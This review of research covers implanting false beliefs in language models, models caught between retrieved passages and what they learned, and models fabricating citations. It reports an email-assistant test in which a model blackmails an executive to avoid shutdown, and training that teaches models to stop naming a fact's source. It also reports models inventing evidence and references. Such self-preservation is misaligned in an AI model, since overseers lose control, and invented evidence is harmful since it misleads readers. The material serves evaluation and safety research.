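Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, while weight editing did poorly. Egregious facts, which contradict basic knowledge, were the exception in the practical tasks. The tests therefore hardly distinguish a fact in the weights from one that is only in the prompt.

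### Resistance to challenge

They do differ on the second axis. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, a second model argued against the implanted fact over four turns.

SDF models mostly kept to the implanted fact, whereas prompted models often abandoned it. For example, when told about the fine-tuning on false information, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

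Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues told an SDF-trained Qwen3-32B to look for contradictions and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but it changed its position in at most about 10% of cases. They caution that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned, so a future model might do better.

A model might also pass such tests by pretending, so the researchers told a model without SDF training to pretend that a false fact was true. It scored well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it asserted the false fact much less often than the SDF model did, at least for subtle falsehoods and false versions of recent events. Pretence therefore does not explain well what SDF does to these kinds of facts.

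The results for egregiously false claims are less consistent. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Internal representation

The third axis uses a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vector h after a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true:

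P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training on statements already known to be true or false sets the weights w and the constant b. Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 statements about ordinary things, such as whether a named airline is a company. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the original answer false.

Most facts passed this probe, whether they came from SDF or a prompt. But the prompted models stopped asserting the same facts when challenged. The vectors depend on the context as well as the weights, so a pass is weak evidence of a lasting change.

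The researchers then ran a harder test on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 subjects they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects to classify the remaining one. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods. The ones it missed were all SDF facts: every false event dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated before.

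However, a probe can separate two groups of facts for reasons unrelated to truth. The synthetic documents contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on features linked to what is normal or expected. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true facts in the probe's training data to reduce such cues, but they do not assume that the model disbelieves every fact the probe detects.

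### The effect of plausibility

A claim's prior plausibility to the model affected all three axes. The researchers measured plausibility before SDF by giving the model a choice between the true and the false answer and recording the probability of the false one. On most tests, that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in SDF's success between facts (r² near 0.6). The model's verbal ratings of plausibility predicted success less well. Accidental forgetting is similar in that facts learned less securely are more easily lost.

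High scores for the most plausible facts may overstate the effect of the training. For events after the model's original training data ended, the researchers chose surprising ones, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and trained the model on versions in which they did not happen. The model already favoured many of these versions before this training, so its answers had little room to change.

### One model for any fact in a tag

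SDF requires a new training run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these runs with one, using a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Each training example has a fact in a tag, a labelled field in the system prompt, followed by a document that presupposes the fact. As in ordinary SDF, the loss covers only the document. Because the fact changes from example to example, the model can learn to write as though whatever the tag contains were true.

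Some of the tags held true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The training set also included the original model's answers to ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. Without these additions, the model often gave the false answers even when the tag was missing.

Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the tag or prompt as its source in either the reasoning or the answer. On simple questions about facts absent from training, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase in the number of facts after that added about 0.1.

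Each training fact came with 100 documents, so adding facts also added training text. A smaller experiment suggests that variety of facts matters more than amount of text. With 40 training facts, increasing the documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower, rising from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

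The researchers compared the prompt-conditioned model with 25 SDF models, each trained on one fact. It came close to them on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, except for events after the training data ended. In practical tasks, it cited the prompt much more often. It was also less likely to keep asserting the false claim when a user objected. In a test of 80 facts, it still asserted the claim after two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model and a higher rate for per-fact SDF.

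### Invented supporting authority

When the prompt-conditioned models accept a fact, they often make up evidence for it. One tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the user pointed out that Apple's history page gives Cupertino in 1976, a version of OLMo-2-7B invented a street address and a 2006 rebranding that had supposedly caused the confusion. A version of Llama 3.1 was given a false economic theorem about raising interest rates during deflation, and it added that a central bankers' handbook had codified the theorem in 1931 and that the National Bureau of Economic Research had confirmed its success.

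Per-fact SDF models also cite fictional research, but much of it comes from their training text. A model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false claim about financial markets attributed the claim to a Dr. Elena Marconi, whose name was in the universe context. The prompt-conditioned models were given only a sentence and made up the rest. They may have learned to do this from their training documents, which presented each false fact confidently and in many cases added supporting detail. Names, dates and institutions in an answer are therefore no sign that the model has any evidence.

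### Training against the measure of belief

After prompt-conditioned SDF, the model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to discourage this. For each prompt, the model produced eight responses, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. A response that acted on the fact scored 1 if it never cited the tag or system prompt, and 0 if it did.

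The belief rate depends heavily on whether the model cites the prompt as the source of the fact, so a higher rate after training is hard to interpret, as the researchers themselves warn. The model may treat the fact more like its own knowledge, or it may only have learned not to mention where the fact came from. In one failed run, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0, because a response with no reasoning has few places to cite the prompt. Testing on other kinds of question helps to show that the behaviour generalises, but it doesn't show which of the two the model learned.

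### The Jacobian lens

The researchers therefore used a Jacobian lens to look for signs of doubt inside the model. A model normally converts only the vector from its last layer into scores for the next token. The lens estimates which words a vector from a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. It multiplies the vector h_l from layer l by a matrix J_l, which approximates how changes at that layer affect the last one, and then converts the result into word scores as the model does with its last-layer vector.

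Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. At the end of the tag, the original Qwen3-8B averaged 0.534 such words across the middle layers for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. A per-fact SDF model averaged 0.006 for the fact it had learned, but 0.324 for false facts it had not learned. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the lens showed almost no difference between them.

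The lens reading is more independent evidence than the belief rate, because the reinforcement learning did not reward a low reading. But the tag may suppress the signs of doubt that the lens detects without making the model treat the claim as knowledge. When well-known falsehoods were in the system prompt without the tag, the lens detected about 0.3 falsity words in the trained models, compared with 1.74 in the original model. Inside the tag, the trained models' count fell to almost zero. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so the old lens had probably not just stopped working.

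After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to keep asserting facts with a higher falsity reading on the lens when a user objected (a rank correlation of −0.37), but before it there was no detectable relationship (+0.03).

### Larger models and facts about the test

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the one larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the share of responses that acted on the tagged fact rose to about 0.9, but most of these cited the prompt, and the share that acted on the fact without citing it stayed at or below 0.2. Larger models may need more training facts, or they may be better at detecting that a claim came from the prompt. By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues tested per-fact SDF on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted implanted facts at least as readily as smaller ones.

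Sutradhar and Roger also tested the method on the use that motivated it. They placed the 27-billion-parameter model, after reinforcement learning, in a simulated job as an email assistant, where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact and in 8 of 120 when the tag stated that the deployment was real, which is not a clear difference. Even without the added fact, the model had rarely remarked that the scenario was a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. The researchers do not claim that the model believes inserted facts about its own situation.

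### Telling real things from invented ones

Training on a single false fact can also make a model more likely to accept other nonexistent things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real or fictional, and recorded the probability of the answer "real". The table shows the averages. Separation is the difference between the other two columns, so a score of 1 would mean the model perfectly distinguished real things from invented ones.

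| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Per-fact SDF (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The loss comes entirely from the model accepting invented things, since its confidence in real ones did not fall. Famous fiction such as Hogwarts was much less affected, with a separation of 0.925 for per-fact SDF. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within noise of the original model's, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Prompt-conditioned training included ordinary answers from the original model, which may explain part of its advantage over per-fact SDF here.

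## What a model answers when retrieved text contradicts what it learned

Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a false fact by fine-tuning, but a single retrieved passage can be enough to change a model's answer. When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge), the answer may follow either one. This is called a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include contradictions between retrieved documents and contradictions within a model's own knowledge that appear when a question is reworded.

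### One question with and without a passage

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. With no documents, the model correctly named Xavier Becerra. They then gave it a passage that named Julian Castro instead. When the prompt told o4-mini to use both the passage and its own knowledge and to give the answer it believed correct, it still answered Becerra. When the prompt told it to check the passage and then treat it as the main basis for the answer, it answered Castro, a wrong answer that a citation to the passage would have fully supported.

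The answer without documents serves as the measure of what the model knows. When exactly one of the two sources is right, there are four main outcomes:

| | Final answer follows the passage | Final answer follows the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the passage is right | Wrong answer corrected | Wrong answer kept |
| Only the model is right | Right answer overturned | Right answer kept |

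The model may also decline to answer, or give an answer that matches neither the passage nor what it learned. A useful test needs both cases where the model's learned answer is right and the passage is wrong, and cases where the reverse is true. Otherwise a model could score perfectly by always ignoring the passage or always copying it.

### Early tests

In an early study, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name or number and checked which of the two the model gave. Their models kept the original answer more often when it was a number or a date, and when the question resembled their training examples. But some of the substitutes made no sense, so a model that ignored them may only have been rejecting nonsense. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) points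 to a passage that names "Heartbreak Hotel" as the team the Lions played at Thanksgiving.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also tested cases in which the document was right and the model was wrong. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects, and altered the answer in some of the documents. When only the document was right, the models adopted its answer 79% to 90% of the time and kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time. When only the model was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus, the most accurate of the six, did so 31% of the time.

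### Measurements from 2026

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced TriState-Bench, which establishes more carefully what each model knows. They asked each model about every fact in three wordings and kept only the facts it got right all three times or wrong all three times. Each model then answered 400 questions in each of three situations. The scores below are for ordinary decoding at temperature zero.

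| Model | Correction (only the passage is right) | Resistance (only the model is right) | Agreement (both are right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3% | 5.3% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% | 1.8% | 93.8% |

All four models named Paris as the capital of France when given no passage, but answered Lyon when a misleading passage named Lyon. The scores count only answers that match the expected text exactly, so they miss correct answers with extra words. That probably explains some of Llama 3's low score when both sources were right, but even under more lenient scoring, no model scored above 13% for resisting misleading passages.

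Larger models kept more of their correct answers when given a false passage in FutureBench, although the prompt also invited them to disagree with the passage. For this test, Lai and Huang used Gemini 3 Flash to help write true and false passages for 3,629 questions about recent events. On events from before the models' training data ended, a false passage overturned 22% of the answers that o4-mini had got right without a passage and 33% of those from GPT-5.1, but 63% to 74% for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 Mini. Each question was asked only once without a passage, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. GPT-5.1, the newest of these models, dates from November 2025, and current models may behave differently.

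In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) kept the question fixed and changed only the supplied facts, which came from Wikidata, a public database. Their benchmark, GRACE, includes 267 questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without the supplied facts, which were wrong. When an ordinary prompt included those facts, the model answered 20% of the questions incorrectly. With AdaCAD, a decoding method that gives the context extra weight, it answered 70% incorrectly.

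The model declined to answer 68% of the questions and answered only 12% correctly, so the 20% does not mean that it kept its right answers. Qwen3.5-35B, a larger model, answered more often, but it was right on only 8% of the equivalent questions and wrong on 72%, even though the prompt permitted it to use its own knowledge.

### When to believe the passage

Suppose that the retrieved context is right 80% of the time and the model 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Only the model is right on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of questions, and only the context is right on 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%. When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore the model in 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or 83% of cases. In general, if m is the model's accuracy and c the context's, the odds in the model's favour are

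m(1 − c) / (c(1 − m))

A system can detect that the two sources disagree, but not that exactly one is right. Both are wrong on another 1% of questions, and if their answers differ on all of these, the share of disagreements in which the model is right falls to 79%. A system that always followed the context would still be right on 80% of questions, compared with 95% for the model alone. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects conflicts by comparing the model's answers with and without documents, and then always follows the documents.

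Now suppose the questions are about who holds an office, and elections since the end of training have reduced the model's accuracy to 30%, while the context's accuracy is 80%. Only the model is right on 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of questions, and only the context is right on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore the context 90% of the time. In general, when exactly one source is right, it is more likely to be the one with the higher overall accuracy.

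A model can give an outdated answer even when its weights contain the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open models preferred an old fact although other prompts could draw out the newer one. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases.

The assumption of independence fails when a web page and the model's training data repeat the same mistake. Suppose this raises the share of questions on which both are wrong from 1% to 4%, with the accuracies still at 95% and 80%. Only the model is then right on 16% of questions, down from 19%, and only the context on 1%, down from 4%. When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore the model 94% of the time, up from 83%. The gap between the two percentages stays at 15 points because it always equals the difference in accuracy, m − c. Shared errors can therefore change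 how much more likely the model is to be right in these cases, but not which source is more likely to be right. They also make agreement less reassuring, since both sources are now wrong four times as often.

An average accuracy is riskier to use for questions it doesn't represent. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right far less often about last month's events, and someone who plants false pages may choose questions that most models answer correctly.

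Pham Van and Tran turn this into an argument against every fixed rule. They give a system 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a share π of contexts is right, a rule that ignores π has the average score

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

which is a straight line between its score when all contexts are right and its score when all are wrong. This holds as long as deployments differ only in π. A system that knows π can use whichever rule is best at that point, so its score is never below any of the lines.

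In their tests with Qwen3.5-35B, the ordinary prompt scored 70.5 points per hundred questions when the contexts were right and −63.9 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, a method that starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40.1 and −8.4. By these figures, the ordinary prompt is the better choice only if more than about 65% of contexts are right.

### What makes a model yield

A model is more likely to adopt a retrieved document's answer when it is less confident in its own. Wu and colleagues found that the lower the probability a model assigned to its own answer without a document, the more often it adopted the document's answer. In FutureBench, all five models tested on older events adopted false answers more often when they had failed to answer the question on their own. For GPT-5.1, the rate was 76% on those questions and 33% on the ones it had answered correctly.

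Models are less likely to follow retrieved text when it is implausible. One ClashEval question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the reference page gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page and 30 mg with it. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, the model answered 20 mg again. Models are therefore more likely to repeat small errors in retrieved text than gross ones, and readers are also less likely to notice the small ones.

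Instructions can affect the answer as much as the retrieved text does. The prompt that made o4-mini answer "Castro" combined a request to check the passage with a rule that gave the passage priority. For events before the training cutoff, this prompt raised the rate at which models adopted false answers from 34% to 87% for o4-mini and from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1. It also made the models sometimes decline to answer when the passage was true, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages fell from 92% to 63%.

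To separate the effects of the two instructions, Lai and Huang tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On 902 questions about events after the models' training ended, this prompt raised adoption of the passage's answer in all five models, to about 97%. Adoption was 2 to 18 points lower with the prompt that also asked for a check. The priority instruction therefore seems to cause the increase, though the prompts also differed in other wording.

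A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to trust its own knowledge worked better on the older events. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 13% of the false answers to questions whose answers it knew, down from 33%, and its accuracy on true passages changed by less than one percentage point. On the newer events, which o4-mini knew little about, its adoption rate fell only from 82% to 75%, and its accuracy on true passages fell by 2.5 points.

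The amount of retrieved text also affects the answers. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four additional documents per question, the models adopted fewer false answers, but they were less accurate overall and more often gave an answer that matched neither the retrieved text nor what they had learned.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding changes how the software chooses each token. It computes the model's probabilities twice, once with the context and once without, and combines them. Jiang and colleagues show that several such methods follow one formula:

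q(y) ∝ p_without(y)^(1 − τ) · p_with(y)^τ

At τ = 0 the context has no effect, and at τ = 1 the model decodes as usual with the context. Contrastive methods mostly use values above 1, which make the exponent on p_without negative and so penalise tokens that the model favoured without the context.

Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 90% and Lyon 10% without a passage, and a false passage changes these to 40% and 60%. Let τ multiply the passage's effect on the log-odds, so that τ = 1 leaves it unchanged. At τ = 2, the setting used by context-aware decoding (CAD), the probability of Paris falls to about 5%. At τ = 0.5, it is 71%. If the passage had been right and the model wrong, τ = 2 would have helped.

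AdaCAD varies the strength with the size of the disagreement. It sets τ to 1 plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, on the assumption that a large difference means the context adds useful information. But the divergence stays the same if the two distributions are swapped. Pham Van and Tran found that with wrong contexts it averaged 0.345 when Llama 3.1 8B's own answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. It was somewhat higher for wrong contexts than for right ones (0.335 against 0.284). A large value is therefore weak evidence against the context, but AdaCAD gives the context more weight when the value is large.

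In return, AdaCAD makes better use of correct contexts. In Pham Van and Tran's test, it answered 93% of the 267 known questions correctly when the supplied facts were right, against 81% with the ordinary prompt. On TriState-Bench, however, AdaCAD corrected slightly fewer errors than ordinary decoding in all four models. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Strong contrast can make answers run on or stop early ("Alexander" for Alexander Fleming), and TriState-Bench requires an exact match, whereas Pham Van and Tran extract the answer from longer texts before comparing it.

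### Conflict-aware decoding

Jiang and colleagues propose a method that can shift the answer towards either the retrieved text or what the model learned. At each token, it compares the highest probabilities in two distributions, one computed with the context and one without. If the prediction with the context is more confident, τ goes above 1, and otherwise it goes below 1. In the Paris example, the highest probabilities are 0.6 with the passage and 0.9 without it, so the method shifts the answer back towards Paris.

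This raised resistance from between 1% and 5% to between 16% and 33%. Correction fell slightly in three of the four models, for example from 89.5% to 85.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The same model's score on Natural Questions, a standard test with reliable passages, fell from 60% to 48%. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. High confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy, so when a model assigns high probability to an outdated fact, the method will favor the wrong answer.

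In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead train a small add-on that gives the model three scores: how well the passage matches the question, whether the two are factually consistent, and whether the model could answer unaided. They report that misleading passages overrode the model's knowledge 29 percentage points less often than with prompting. On GRACE, however, the method scored 17.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 27.5 for the ordinary prompt. Pham Van and Tran found no trained version to download, so they retrained it for this test, and their copy may be weaker than the original.

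### An adjustable prior on the context

Pham Van and Tran's own system lets the operator state how often the context is likely to be right. The model first lists what it knows about the question and the supplied facts, six times over. A small trained network gives each statement a confidence, partly according to how many of the six lists contain it. The model then reports separately what the context supports and what its own knowledge supports. A second trained component estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is correct, and adjusts the candidates that came from the context:

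logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, π is the operator's estimate and π₀ = 0.25 is the share of right contexts in the training data. If the operator sets π to 0.8, the odds of every answer from the context rise twelvefold, so a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.75. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 0.5 and otherwise declines to answer.

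On the 267 known questions with wrong contexts, the system was right 32% of the time and wrong 16.5% of the time. In tests that mixed right and wrong contexts in different proportions, it was never significantly worse than the best of the other methods and often much better, by up to 26 points. But in these tests the researchers set π to the true proportion, which an operator would have to estimate. At π = 0.25, the system scored 64.3 on right contexts with Qwen3.5-35B, compared with 70.5 for the ordinary prompt. The system needs labelled training data for each model and takes five to six seconds per question.

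The system did worse on data other than the data it was built on. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer, it scored −29.1 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with −9.5 for a method that ignores documents. Its probabilities were far too high, averaging 0.49 for answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the model was wrong 60% of the time on its own, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen3.5-35B, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. Increasing π to 0.99 raised its score to 8.8.

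## Whether cited sources exist and support the claim

In tests of knowledge conflict, researchers supply the passage, so they know it exists. A reader who receives a reference in a model's answer cannot be sure that the source exists, because the model may have generated the reference from its weights instead of copying it from a search result in its context.

When a model composes a reference, it predicts what a reference on the subject would look like. If thousands of papers cite a work, the most probable author, title and year are usually the real ones. For a rarely cited work, the model may combine a real author with a plausible title and a well-known journal, and so cite a work that doesn't exist. It can also invent web addresses, because many follow a pattern, such as a site's name followed by a date and the words of a headline. A reference copied from search results avoids this problem,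 but the page may have gone offline since the search engine recorded it, or may not contain the claim.

Suppose an answer states that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and cites a source. The citation can fail in five ways:

| Failure | What is wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The book or page never existed | Searching catalogues and web archives |
| Wrong details | The book exists, but has another author or year | Comparing it with the publisher's record |
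| Dead address | The page existed but no longer loads | Finding an archived copy |
| No support | The page gives only the bridge's height | Reading the page |
| Attached afterwards | The page gives 1932, but the model didn't use it | Changing the page and asking again |

### References from memory

Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 subjects and checked the 636 references by hand. 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist, according to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

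Many newer models do no better. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Half of the roughly 332,000 references had no close match. The share without a match ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, and was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51% for GPT-5. It was also higher for references with later dates, rising from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025, a year the models' training data barely covered.

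The prompt probably raised these rates. It demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references on a narrow subject and forbade an empty list, so a model that could cite only six real papers on the subject had to invent the rest or break the instructions. Naser's audit of ten models in four academic fields ranked the models differently, with rates from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek V3.1 invented 14% of its references in *GHOSTCITE* and 29% in Naser's audit, while Llama 4 Maverick invented 46% and 33%. A fabrication rate therefore describes a model on a particular task. When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained any.

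Automatic checks also make mistakes. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that his software had classed as fabricated, and it found 8 of them. It also found 71 of 75 near matches. Naser's main fabrication rates don't count near matches as real, so they are somewhat too high. Xu, Qiu and colleagues manually checked 400 references that had been classed as invalid and found 8 errors. A database entry doesn't prove that a paper exists either. Xu, Qiu and colleagues describe a 2018 article on hardware security that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite it. They could find no copy, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal.

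Repeating the request helps somewhat to screen out invented references, because models reproduce real ones more consistently. In Naser's data, 89% of the works that a model cited in at least two repeats of a prompt were real, and 96% of the works that at least three models cited were real. But both filters favour famous works and would discard many obscure but real ones.

Asking a model whether a reference is real works badly. Xu, Qiu and colleagues gave the 13 models in their study 100 references, half of them valid, and the average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

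### What search changes

A model with search doesn't have to rely on memory for its references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a test of models in medicine by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025). Models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while models with search avoided inventing them.

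*GHOSTCITE* found no such benefit. Switching on search and step-by-step reasoning together raised the average fabrication rate from 52.7% to 54.8%. GPT-5's rate rose from 43% to 59%, while that of Baidu's ERNIE fell from 76% to 68%. Because both settings changed at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of search. The study also turned them on through a third-party service, which may not have given the models their developers' own search tools.

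A model can describe a real work incorrectly even when it uses its developer's own search tool. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format. Search was always on. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were fully correct.

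If errors were spread at random, fewer than a quarter of the entries would be error-free at this field accuracy. More were, so the errors must cluster in certain entries. Rao and Callison-Burch found that author, title and venue were often wrong together, which happens when a model returns the record of another paper. Other entries had a single wrong field, such as a page number.

Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that the models rely on memory even when they can search, but poor search coverage of new papers could also be a cause. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60% for those published in 2025 to 35% for those published in 2026, although both years came after its knowledge cutoff. The researchers attribute that fall to slow indexing. They didn't run the models with search off, so we don't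 know how much search improved accuracy.

Copying the details from a database worked better than generating them. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3% when the models revised their entries against records that a program had fetched from bibliographic services. This revision made 0.8% of the results worse, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and corrected in a single step.

### Addresses with no archived copy

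Rao and colleagues examined about 23,000 web addresses from ten older systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They requested each address and looked up those that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a failed address as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of addresses failed, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy and so apparently never existed.

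But the archive doesn't contain every page that ever existed. A real page that disappeared before the archive saved it looks the same as an invented one. Let s be the share of a system's addresses that are dead but archived, h the share that are dead and unarchived, and a the fraction of real dead pages that the archive holds. Real dead pages then make up s/a of the addresses, and the truly fabricated share is

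f = h − s(1 − a)/a

The table applies this formula to five of the systems. The last column gives the archive coverage at which missing copies would account for every apparent fabrication.

| System | Dead, no copy (h) | Dead, copy exists (s) | Fabricated if a = 80% | Coverage at which f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 19% |
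| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 6.6% | 1.9% | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 62% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% | – |

If the archive holds about two-thirds of the dead pages these systems cite, OpenAI's deep research system may have invented almost none of the pages it cited, but Gemini's would still have invented many.

Rao and colleagues' rates are estimates rather than the lower bounds they claim, because there are errors in both directions. Gaps in the archive inflate the fabricated count, as they concede in a footnote. The count can also be too low, because some sites answer a request for a nonexistent page with a general page instead of an error, which can make an invented address look live. One of the reasons they give for calling the rates lower bounds is weaker than this. They didn't count addresses where the server refused access, but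 when they opened a sample of these in a real browser, 99.7% were live, so leaving them out hides very few fabrications.

GPT-4o search preview and three other OpenAI models had no stale addresses. Together they gave roughly 110 dead addresses, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If these had been real pages, the archive should have had copies of some, so the models probably made up the addresses. A collection error is also possible, because the researchers extracted addresses from the answers by pattern matching, and a single extra character can turn a live address into one that is both dead and unarchived.

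Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports, and 10.7% of the addresses they cited had no archived copy, against 4.8% for models that answer after a simpler search. This difference may not hold for deep research agents in general, because Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than six of the eight simpler systems. The closest comparison is between the two systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the rate was 13.3% for deep research and 4.8% for ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that writing from many pages at once may lead a model to blend their addresses, but they could not inspect either system to check.

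A link can be dead even when the model didn't invent it. In a second collection, Rao and colleagues took addresses directly from the results that search tools returned to three newer models, and between 4.2% and 9.4% of these also failed.

### Citing only what the search returned

Some interfaces list the pages that a search returned, so a tester can check whether a cited address came from the search. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet service to gpt-5.4-nano, the model behind the ChatGPT answers in their study. They repeated this 13 times on 11 days, ending on 7 October 2026. All 22,315 addresses in the answers were among the pages that the model's searches had returned, as were all 2,107 addresses in a smaller set of answers about business software.

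The model chose its citations from a ranked list of search results. On average, it consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

This result covers one small model, reached through an API, on commercial questions for which relevant pages are plentiful, so it doesn't refute the rates that Rao and colleagues found in older systems. It does show that a search product can operate without inventing addresses. Software can guarantee this by rejecting any link that isn't on the list of retrieved pages, and Rao and colleagues recommend restricting links to pages the system has visited. This check wouldn't catch pages that have gone offline since the search engine indexed them.

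### Checking links before answering

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a short program that checks whether a URL loads and, if the server returns a "not found" error, looks for an archived copy. They gave it to three models as a tool so the models could replace bad links before finishing an answer. They report that, on 435 questions, the share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

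The researchers' breakdown of the final answers is less favourable to GPT-5.1. It lists 0.6% of the model's links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, 2.4% in total. A further 10% to 20% of each model's links gave no clear result, mostly because sites block automated requests. When they opened 600 such links from an earlier collection in a browser, 11% were dead.

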